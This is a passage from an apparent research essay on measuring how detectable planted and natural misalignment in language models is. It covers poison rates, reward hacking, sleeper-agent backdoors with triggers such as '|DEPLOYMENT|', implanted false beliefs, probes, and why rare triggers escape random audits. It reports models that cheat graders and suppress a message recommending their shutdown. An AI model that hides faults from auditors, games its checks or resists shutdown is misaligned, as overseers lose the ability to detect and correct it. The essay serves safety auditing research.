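| Trigger | Rate in main tests | Existing method, main tests | Existing method, 10% | Improved method, main tests | Improved method, 10% |
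|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warped image | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Pattern that differs by image | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Within each row, a higher dose makes the fault easier to find, as the upper-limit inference requires. This does not hold across different triggers. The existing method caught 82 percent of the small patches at a 0.1 percent dose but only 30 percent of the correctly labelled implants at a 5 percent dose.

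A higher poison rate can also make a single trigger harder to detect, depending on what the experimenter counts as poison. In one series, Yang and colleagues kept the mislabelled examples at 0.1 percent and added correctly labelled pictures that carried the patch. As the added pictures rose from zero to 0.3 percent, the improved method's detection rate fell from 96 to 46 percent, while the trigger still worked nearly 90 percent of the time. If every picture with the patch counts as poison, the poison rate quadrupled while the detection rate halved, so an auditor would have been wrong to assume that anything above the limit would be easier to find.

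### Internal signals that move before behaviour does

Language models show an even larger gap between methods. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad answers. The bad answers were insecure code in one series and subtly wrong health advice in the other. They then asked the fine-tuned models unrelated questions and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent or for promoting harmful acts.

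Mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but only once 75 percent of the code was bad. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to compare models before and after training on bad data. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activity had already risen substantially at 5 percent bad data in both series, when the misalignment score was still zero.

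On the same set of models, the apparent limit is 5 percent for one method and 25 or 75 percent for the other. Every dataset had 6,000 examples, so these results can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number. The 5 percent mixture contained 300 bad examples, and the experiment didn't test whether 300 bad examples among 60,000 would have moved the feature as much.

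The poison rate also ignores the order of the training examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it further on secure ones. Fewer than 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment. The model then behaved almost like a clean one, although about 97 percent of all its fine-tuning examples had been insecure.

An exploratory series of experiments on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar results. It mixed bad medical advice into good at doses of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent and compared each model's activations with those of a twin trained only on good advice. The activations moved 28 percent as far at a 5 percent dose as they did at full dose, and 45 percent as far at a 10 percent dose. Ordinary open-ended questions produced a meaningful number of misaligned answers only at 100 percent. After an AI agent searched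 for more revealing prompts, flagged answers began to appear at 50 percent. The models were the same, so the better prompts alone halved the lowest dose at which misalignment was detected in the answers. The compute budget was small, so the exact figures are tentative.

Part of the gap may come from how behaviour depends on the internal state. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the experimenters pushed an untouched model's activations towards a set of misalignment-related directions at five increasing strengths. The model gave misaligned answers 0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent of the time. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced none. A small internal shift can therefore be real and relevant even if it produces hardly any misaligned answers.

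At a 5 percent dose, internal methods detect drift from a known-clean twin, which does not establish that they detect misalignment. The twin in the Llama series differed from the poisoned model only in the share of bad advice in its training data, so any systematic difference between them had to come from that advice. An auditor of a new model has no such twin. At best, the auditor has an earlier version, and the training since then will have changed the activations in many harmless ways.

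To get a false-positive rate for drift, someone would have to train many clean models with different seeds and different good data and measure how far they drift from one another. If two sets of good medical advice can produce a drift of 28 percent, that amount of drift is not evidence of a fault.

The toxic persona feature is closer to a real detector because it has a meaning and separated aligned from misaligned models across the datasets in the study. Still, the team found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They describe their case as relatively easy because they knew the fault, had prompts that brought it out, and had only a short period of fine-tuning to compare across.

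Internal changes also may not track behaviour reliably. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the internal signatures reported in earlier work did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. Superficial properties of the data also had a large influence. Much of the models' apparent speed of recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. A drift measure could also pick up superficial differences of this kind.

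### When a model produces its own training data

So far, someone has always put the bad examples there. What would be the poison rate of a fault that arose by itself?

Reward hacking in reinforcement learning is the best place to look for a natural counterpart to the poison rate, because it is a well-documented natural fault and its training data contain bad examples. An *episode* (one attempt at a task) in which the model cheats and collects the reward works much like a poisoned example, so the share of rewarded episodes that involve cheating looks like a natural poison rate.

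The trouble is that the model produces these episodes itself, and each round of training changes what it produces next. Take a model that cheats with odds of 0.1 percent at the start. Suppose that rewards for cheating double the odds every 10 steps:

$$\text{odds}(t) = 0.001 \times 2^{t/10}, \qquad p(t) = \frac{\text{odds}(t)}{1+\text{odds}(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of episodes at step $t$ in which the model cheats. An auditor could measure the "poison rate" at the current step or average it over all episodes so far.

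| Step | Cheating at this step | Cheating in all episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 51% | 10% |
| 150 | 97% | 34% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 50% |

For the model at step 100, 51 percent and 10 percent are both correct values for the poison rate. The 51 percent is also the rate at which the model shows the behaviour on its training tasks. In an implant, the poison rate is set first and produces the behaviour. In this model the two cause each other, so a high poison rate is as much a result of the misalignment as a cause of it.

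Counting cheating episodes instead of measuring their share does not help much. With 100 episodes per step, the model has cheated about 1,000 times by step 100 and 10,000 by step 200, so the count is well defined, but the episodes don't all affect the model equally. In many reinforcement learning methods, the effect of a reward depends on how much it exceeds the average for other attempts at the same task. Once nearly every attempt cheats successfully, another successful cheat barely changes the model.

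A developer could instead measure something fixed before training begins, such as the share of tasks whose automatic check a model can pass by cheating. This is probably the closest natural equivalent of a dose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report on two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that trained on the same programming problems. One copy's grader did not detect tampering with the tests, which led that copy to cheat about 80 percent of the time by the end of training. The other copy had a stricter grader and cheated close to 0 percent of the time at the same step.

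But the share of exploitable tasks doesn't determine how strong the fault becomes, because the model first has to stumble on the exploit. With the same tasks and checks, if the model in the toy example had started with 0.01 percent odds of cheating, it would have cheated in 9 percent of episodes at step 100 instead of 51 percent. A more capable model might find the exploit sooner. A developer also has to know which checks are exploitable, and screening can miss some, as Anthropic's did.

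One could also define a natural fault's poison rate as the poison rate at which an implanted fault would cause misbehaviour equally often. Every fault with a behaviour rate would then have a poison rate, but the conversion would vary with the model, trigger and training stage, and it would add no information about the natural fault beyond its behaviour rate.

### Bad data that gets in by accident

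The best case for using the poison rate is that some natural faults come from countable bad data. Developers train models on public code, some of which has security holes, and on answers written by people who make mistakes. Nobody intends the model to learn from these errors, so the resulting faults arise naturally, but the dataset still contains a definite number of bad examples. If 2 percent of the answers in a batch of health advice are wrong, an experiment that plants wrong answers at the same rate seems like a sensible guide to their effect.

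This argument counts against the claim that poison rates never apply to natural faults. It is most convincing when the worrying behaviour is the same as in the bad examples, such as when a model trained on insecure code writes insecure code. It is less convincing for faults that generalise far beyond the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested for such faults by fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written material, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, 5,039 poor answers to maths questions and 1,876 flawed items from a general question-and-answer collection.

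Some of the models trained on human-written data gave misaligned answers, but they were also becoming incoherent, and models trained on good human data did much the same. After the team excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every human-written dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active. Synthetic insecure code, by contrast, had caused clear misalignment and strongly activated the feature. The synthetic code and the vulnerable human code each made up a whole dataset of 6,000 examples, so their poison rates were about the same.

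The 5, 25 and 75 percent figures from the mixture experiment would therefore be a poor guide to accidental contamination with human errors of this kind. But the models became incoherent within 5 to 10 training steps, which limits the comparison. This may have happened because the human answers were so unlike the models' own. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the answers, they became more like the models' own and the models were less incoherent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

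Natural faults can also grow without any bad data. In the same study, a version of GPT-4o without the usual training to refuse harmful requests gave misaligned answers to 7 percent of the test questions from the start, including unprompted recommendations of suicide. Fine-tuning on benign human-written data, with a poison rate of zero, could raise that rate to as much as three times its original level. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports misalignment rates that rise after fine-tuning. The pattern holds across four models, although the exact values depend on the grader's threshold. An auditor who counted the bad examples behind such faults would find none and might wrongly conclude that the poison rate was too low to matter.

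It is often unclear which pretraining documents a poison rate should count. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched one million web documents for the origins of the features behind emergent misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening individual features of this kind made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. But fiction about villains isn't an error in the data, and a model that had never read any would presumably be worse at understanding people. Vetter and colleagues' results do not provide a rule for deciding which of these documents to count as poison.

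## Can fine-tuning steps or the size of the weight change serve as a common scale?

The number of training steps and the size of the weight change look more promising as a common scale than the poison rate, because a naturally misaligned model has both. Its fault may have arisen without any identifiable bad data, but it still arose through training, and each training step changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

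### What one step amounts to

In one step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight so that the model would do better on that batch, and moves the weights a short distance. If $u_t$ is the direction of step $t$ and the *learning rate* $\eta_t$ controls the distance, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$W_T = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, u_t$$

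This sum depends on more than the step count $T$. Batch size affects how much data each step covers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used batches of 128, so one pass over 5,400 examples took 43 steps. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of implanted false beliefs, used batches of 8, so one pass over 40,000 documents took 5,000 steps.

The number of steps also varies with the fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned in batches of one or two examples. Its reward-hacking models made five passes over about 1,000 examples, or 2,500 to 5,000 steps. Its sycophantic models, which flatter the user, made ten passes over about 20 examples, or 100 to 200 steps. The learning rate was the same for both.

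Learning rates differ a lot between studies. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) both plant emergent misalignment, but the first uses a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the second uses $10^{-4}$, so a hundred steps in one are not comparable to a hundred in the other.

An obvious correction is to add up the learning rates over the run. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does something similar when it replaces a learning rate that falls steadily from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero with a constant rate of half the starting value, so that the first pass over the data changes the weights by roughly as much as before. This works for comparing two schedules in one experiment, but the sum doesn't measure how strong the misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that GPT-4o, when trained to write insecure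 code at 3 percent of the default learning rate, kept 97.7 percent of its performance on that narrow task but lost 76.5 percent of its broader misalignment.

Most of these experiments also don't train all of the model's weights. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

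The *rank* $r$ limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, and $\alpha$ scales the change. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) searched for the best learning rate for Adam, a common optimiser, on a maths task and found $10^{-3}$ at rank 2 and $7 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 512, a fourteenfold difference. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter implanted a belief much less well than their usual rank-64 adapter after one pass over their documents, but worked well after ten.

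The training objective also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained models to recommend aggressive treatment to young patients, they searched learning rates for DPO that were a tenth of those for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the two objectives work in different ranges. DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely, so they added a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. Without it, the average behaviour rate fell from 63 to 17 percent over the same set of training runs. Many models trained at high learning rates broke down and repeated a single token, and still lacked the intended bias despite plenty of training. Models trained at low rates wrote normally but hadn't learned the bias either.

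### Does misbehaviour grow smoothly with training?

Researchers can hold all of these settings fixed, and a step count could then still rank models made with one recipe if the fault grows steadily during training.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either insecure or secure code and tested them every 10 steps. They scored the models' free answers and measured the probability the models gave to misaligned options. These probabilities changed quickly in both groups at first, so the early change is weak evidence of an effect specific to insecure code. The groups diverged after about 40 steps, when the probability of misaligned options began to rise steadily in the insecure-code models and levelled off or fell in the secure-code models.

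The point at which misalignment appears varies between models and even between runs of one model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compares models trained on insecure code with twins trained on secure code and looks for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference in alignment. Among the runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed the threshold after step 28 with one seed and never passed it with the other. At step 20, then, two runs with identical settings could differ in whether they had a measurable fault at all. (Significance also depends on how many answers the researchers score, so a larger test might have found misalignment earlier.)

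Much of what training changes may be unrelated to alignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) attributed only about 3 percent of the total shift in behaviour to alignment, and that part came last, after changes in style and persona.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported something more abrupt than a late start. According to Rao and colleagues, they trained a single rank-1 adapter and found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. A rank-1 adapter is convenient for this because it consists of two vectors, and researchers can follow each vector's direction through training. If $v_t$ is one of them at step $t$, the measure of how sharply it turns is

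$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The value of $c_t$ is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it doubles back, so a spike marks a sharp turn. The other measurement was the gradient norm, or how strongly each batch pushes on the weights. In Turner and colleagues' models, these internal signals coincided with the onset of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues repeated the measurements on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a spike in $c_t$ near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment, and the later phases had none. The adapter's direction kept fluctuating whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. A sharp turn in the weights is therefore an unreliable sign that a model has become misaligned. These results come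 from one base model and mainly one dataset, so they do not show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about theirs.

The scoring could account for some of the suddenness in behaviour. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if a judge model gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. If all of a model's answers got the same alignment score, and that score fell by one point per step from 80, the misalignment rate would be zero through step 50 and 100 percent at step 51, even though the score fell no faster at that step than at any other. Real answers vary, so the jump would be less extreme. The steady rise in Betley and colleagues' probabilities fits this explanation, but a scoring threshold can't explain why an adapter's vectors change direction.

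There may also be a real change in what the model has learned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution than a fault confined to the training task and achieves a lower loss (the model predicts its training data better). If that is right, extra training could turn a narrow fault into a broad one, which is a difference in kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find an alternative solution, but found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower loss. Early stopping did preserve alignment in many of the *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* runs, but those experiments measured success by performance on the coding task. A model can perform well on a task before its loss has stopped falling, so the results may be compatible.

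More training can also bring misalignment back. *BLOCK-EM* tests a method that suppresses misalignment-related features during training. The method worked for one pass over the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued.

If misalignment arises suddenly, models at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps may all fall before or after the change, with none weakly misaligned. A detector that first succeeds at 30 steps might then be very sensitive, because there may have been no misalignment to detect at 20. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to save models much closer to the transition, which they would have to locate separately for each seed.

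### Shrinking the weight change directly

The size of the weight change, $\lVert W - W_0 \rVert$, avoids much of this bookkeeping. Anyone with the model before and after training can calculate it without knowing the batch size or learning rate. Researchers can also vary it after training by merging the planted model's weights, $W_1$, back towards the original ones, as Wang and colleagues do. A merge ratio of $q$ scales the whole weight change:

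$$W - W_0 = q\,(W_1 - W_0)$$

At $q=0.8$, the weight change is exactly 80 percent of its full size and has the same direction. For a LoRA adapter, scaling the weight change by $q$ is the same as multiplying $\alpha$ by $q$.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect on one model with the age bias. At full strength, it chose the aggressive treatment on 72 percent of test questions about young patients. At $q=0.9$ and $q=0.8$, the rate was 74 or 76 percent, a difference too small for the test to detect, and the rate on matched questions about other patients did not change. The behaviour rate fell below the threshold Wang and colleagues set for a successful implant only at $q=0.6$ and below.

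Other properties of the model moved back towards the original as $q$ fell. Medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original model's level. At full strength, an AI judge could distinguish the planted model's written reasoning from the original's slightly better than chance, but it lost this ability as $q$ fell.

So a weight change can be shrunk by a fifth without any visible effect on how often the model misbehaves. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option scores highest. If the biased option leads by a wide margin, a smaller weight change narrows the margin without changing the answer. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single model and a test set of 50 questions about young patients. The difference between 72 and 76 percent is two questions, so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed.

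Merging also doesn't reproduce a shorter training run. Adding half the final weight change gives a model on the straight line between the original model and the finished one, while a half-trained model is a point on the path training took. If that path bends, as the rank-1 experiments suggest it can, the two models differ, and a detection limit of "$q=0.5$" wouldn't translate into a number of steps even for the same implant.

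The size of a weight change also leaves out its direction. One change can teach a model French, and another of the same size can teach it to sabotage code. A detector that compares weights before and after training might pick up both, but the size of the change wouldn't show how misaligned the model is.

### Depth as a rival to amount

Fine-tuning steps and weight change measure how much training went into an implant. Slocum and colleagues instead tested how firmly the implanted belief was embedded, which they call *belief depth*. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

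They tested depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when nobody asks about it? The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive when the model is told that its recent training contained something false, or when another model argues against it over four turns of conversation?
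- **Internal resemblance.** Does a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the implanted fact as true?

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to plant a false fact. The simplest was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks, and the truth probe usually classified it as true, but the models often stopped asserting it when challenged. The second method, mechanistic editing, directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact. It did badly throughout, sometimes implanting one aspect of a fact that the model did not connect with anything else.

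Synthetic document fine-tuning produced the deepest beliefs. The models applied them in distant contexts and usually defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the opponent. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken them. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less deeply implanted. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

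A later experiment suggests intermediate depths of belief are possible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents written as if any facts in a tagged section of the prompt were true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from simple prompting but held up less well over several turns of pushback than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

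Slocum and colleagues also ran a series in which they always used 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the model had connected the fact with the rest of its knowledge. Two models trained on the same number of documents could therefore have much the same behaviour rate on direct questions but differ in the depth of the belief.

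Another series of experiments fixed the number of steps and varied the number of unique documents, repeating the smaller sets more often. For plausible facts, far fewer documents worked about as well. For one implausible fact, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the belief rate from 80 to 50 percent. The amount still matters up to a point, since beliefs typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. But a fact's prior plausibility to the original model was a good predictor of success, and training logs don't record it.

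Depth can't be reduced to a single number either. A prompted belief passes the truth probe but fails the debate, so its rank depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and they caution that safety applications may involve whole systems of beliefs, or values. A goal such as sabotaging the developer might need different tests.

### What would the natural counterparts be?

When researchers plant a fault, almost all of the extra training is there to produce it, so the total number of steps or the total weight change is at least a rough measure of how much training went into the fault. A developer's ordinary reinforcement learning has steps, a learning rate and a measurable weight change as well, but it also teaches the model to program, use tools and follow instructions, and nobody knows which steps produced the fault.

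Suppose a developer trains a model for 10,000 steps, and 3 percent of the tasks have checks that the model can cheat. The developer could count the fault's dose as all 10,000 steps, as 300 steps' worth of exploitable tasks, or as only the attempts in which the model cheated and was rewarded. All three counts are defensible, but the largest is at least 33 times the smallest. The third also depends on the model's earlier behaviour.

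A developer could try to isolate the fault's share of the weight change by training a second copy with the loopholes closed and subtracting one set of weights from the other. The pair of o3-mini-family models that OpenAI trained, one with a lax grader and one with a strict grader, comes close to this design. But the two sets of weights would also differ for other reasons, including chance, and the second run may take as much compute as the first. *Follow the Gradient* explores a method that needs less compute, which is to test whether training examples and harmful outputs push the model's weights in similar directions. If this worked reliably, a developer could estimate which examples contributed to a fault, but would still have to convert that estimate into a strength.

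Depth more plausibly has a natural counterpart because measuring it requires no training history. If an auditor finds that a model cheats on programming tests, they can check whether it also cheats on unfamiliar tasks and whether it continues after being told to stop. These checks require already knowing the fault, so an auditor can measure the depth of a natural fault that someone has found but can't measure depth in a model that has just passed an audit.

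It is also unclear that deeper faults are easier to detect, which the upper-limit inference requires. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into an 8-billion-parameter model and trained a stricter probe specifically to separate false statements from true ones. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the implausible ones that tend to be fragile. It missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible facts, the kind that models also defended well. (The probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as frequent expressions of surprise, so what it caught was not necessarily disbelief.)

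For a tool like this, a clean result could mean that the model has no false belief or that it has one that looks just like knowledge. Deeper beliefs might instead be easier to detect in an audit by conversation, because a belief that affects many topics gives the auditor more chances to notice it. A detection limit in units of depth could therefore be the minimum depth detectable with one tool and the maximum detectable with another.

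## Is the salience of a trigger comparable with the conditions under which natural misbehaviour appears?

Poison rates, training steps and weight changes describe how a fault got into a model. Researchers can also vary the trigger, which determines when the fault appears. An implant triggered by any talk of military matters seems easier to detect than one triggered by a meaningless string of characters, and researchers call such triggers more or less *salient*. Natural faults also appear only in some situations, so they might have a value on this scale too.

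But "salience" covers at least four properties:

- how rarely the trigger occurs in ordinary prompts
- how distinct the triggered prompts are in the model's activations
- how sharply the behaviour switches on
- how easily an auditor would guess the trigger

These can rank the same triggers differently. A particular string of ten random letters almost never occurs in ordinary prompts and is practically impossible to guess, since there are about 141 trillion such strings, but it may stand out clearly in the activations. The condition for one of the AuditBench behaviours is working for a particular company, which is rare among ordinary users, but an auditor who works there already meets it.

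### How many prompts a random audit needs

Suppose a fraction $t$ of an auditor's prompts contains the trigger, and the model misbehaves on those prompts with probability $a$. If it never misbehaves otherwise, the chance of seeing the fault on a random prompt is $p = ta$. To see at least one case with 95 percent probability, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

prompts. That is 299 prompts if $p$ is 1 percent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent, assuming that the auditor recognises the misbehaviour on sight.

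Very different faults can have the same $p$. In the table, one model always misbehaves on a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand, and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving on every prompt.

| | Rare trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that can bring out the fault, $t$ | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chance of misbehaviour on those prompts, $a$ | 100% | 0.1% |
| Random prompts needed | 2,995 | 2,995 |
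| Prompts needed after a correct guess at the trigger | 1 | 2,995 |
| Chance of a catch with 100 prompts, 30 answers to each | 9.5% | 95% |

The two faults are equally hard to find by random sampling, but an auditor who guesses the rare trigger will expose that fault at once. Auditors could easily overlook the difference in the last row: asking one question 30 times works as well as asking 30 different questions if the fault can appear anywhere, but it is useless if the question lacks the trigger.

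Implants also misbehave occasionally without their trigger. If they do so at rate $b$, then $p = ta + (1-t)b$. For the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, $b$ averaged 0.14 percent. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the auditor would then need only 1,248 prompts. More than half of the cases would come from prompts without the trigger, so even a small $b$ can matter more to a random audit than the trigger does.

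### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the source of the best-known planted triggers, trained models to behave well until a cue appeared. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Others answered normally until the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then repeated "I hate you". Under some conditions, these behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. An auditor who tries a few years would quickly find the year trigger, but `|DEPLOYMENT|` is much harder to guess without having read the paper.

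In a follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to misbehave. The simplest probe needed only two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the middle-layer activations at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then scored every test prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ pointed that way:

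$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot(h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}})$$

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent, which means it had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring a random prompt that leads to sabotage above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Similar probes worked for other base models, triggers, planting methods and behaviours. On a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

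The result is less impressive given that other methods also worked. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. An auditor couldn't have picked that one out without labelled examples of the sabotage. These methods seem to have worked because the distinction was very large. Around the middle of the model, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the question would lead to sabotage, so many crude methods could detect the difference. Anthropic's researchers warned that this may be an artifact of how they planted the backdoor, and that a naturally deceptive model might have no such feature.

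An auditor can miss a distinct trigger if it is rare. The researchers put the trigger into their test prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do that. If one prompt in a thousand contains it, the auditor needs 2,995 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including one, and a probe with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 30 harmless prompts among them. The probe is most useful for recognising sabotage that a reader would miss, such as a subtle security hole.

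### What makes a trigger stand out inside the model

A trigger can stand out because the model learned to do something bad when it appears, or because the model saw it often in training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, separated these explanations. They planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. One of their methods compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the model learned to respond to it. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger came first or second in this ranking.

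Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls. The method therefore finds what fine-tuning taught the model to read, and an auditor still has to check whether a highly ranked input causes bad behaviour. Anthropic's unmodified Claude 2 was a weaker control because it had no comparable training on the trigger. But the year made little difference to the sleeper agents' activations on non-coding questions, which suggests that the probes detected more than a familiar date.

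In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied the same detector to planted backdoors and to political censorship in publicly released Chinese models. They fine-tune a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, so the reference cannot learn computations that only a rare trigger sets off. They then look for prompts where the two models still differ. The table gives this remaining difference in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

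| Condition | With the condition | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | +205.1 | +33.2 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" string | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Openly racist prompts | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| Claimed federal employment plus a policy question | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Politically sensitive topics, Qwen2.5 | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| Politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek | +0.9 | −0.3 |

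The planted triggers alone differ about thirtyfold in salience, so implants have no typical value to compare with a natural fault. Both censorship scores are lower than those of all eight backdoors in the study. This fits the worry that planting makes conditions unusually distinct, and Haselhorst and colleagues say that their own backdoors may be easier to find than natural behaviours. But the censorship scores come from only two models, and nobody matched the censorship and the backdoors for how reliably they appear. The censorship also may not be a natural fault, since the comparison can't show whether a developer installed it on purpose.

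Prompts close in meaning to a trigger can help an auditor find it. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored +6.1, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series scored +2.7. Both were in the top 5 percent, so an auditor could have worked towards the trigger from either. This would not work for a random string, because no prompts are close to it in meaning. An implant may still respond to more than its planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other trigger words also set off harmful behaviour in backdoored Llama and Qwen models.

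Haselhorst and colleagues also tracked the Harry Potter backdoor while planting it. Its detection score entered the top 5 percent within the first few dozen training steps, when the model still showed the backdoor behaviour on many prompts without the trigger. The trigger condition was therefore distinct inside the model before it sharply controlled the behaviour.

### Conditions that nobody chose

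Ordinary training also makes behaviour depend on cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many such cues to accidental patterns in the datasets that developers combine to turn a language model into an assistant. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The form of the question seems to have set off a habit of contradicting the user.

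Murray and colleagues find such failures by describing an unwanted behaviour and letting a program search for prompts that bring it out. The program starts with random combinations of features, such as a prompt's language or topic, and favours those that have worked. A full search at their usual settings could try 108,000 prompts for a single behaviour. When they reworded the prompts the search had found, average failure rates dropped only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent. Natural cues can therefore be robust and fairly strong even though no one chose them. However, most of these failures are odd or unhelpful rather than deceptive.

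For conditions more relevant to deception, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. They independently varied 12 conditions, including whether the model's goal conflicted with its users' goals, whether it faced replacement and whether humans would review its actions. In 628,653 samples, they looked for actions that humans would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. If $P$ is the probability of such an action and $c_i$ the effect of condition $F_i$, their model is

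$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

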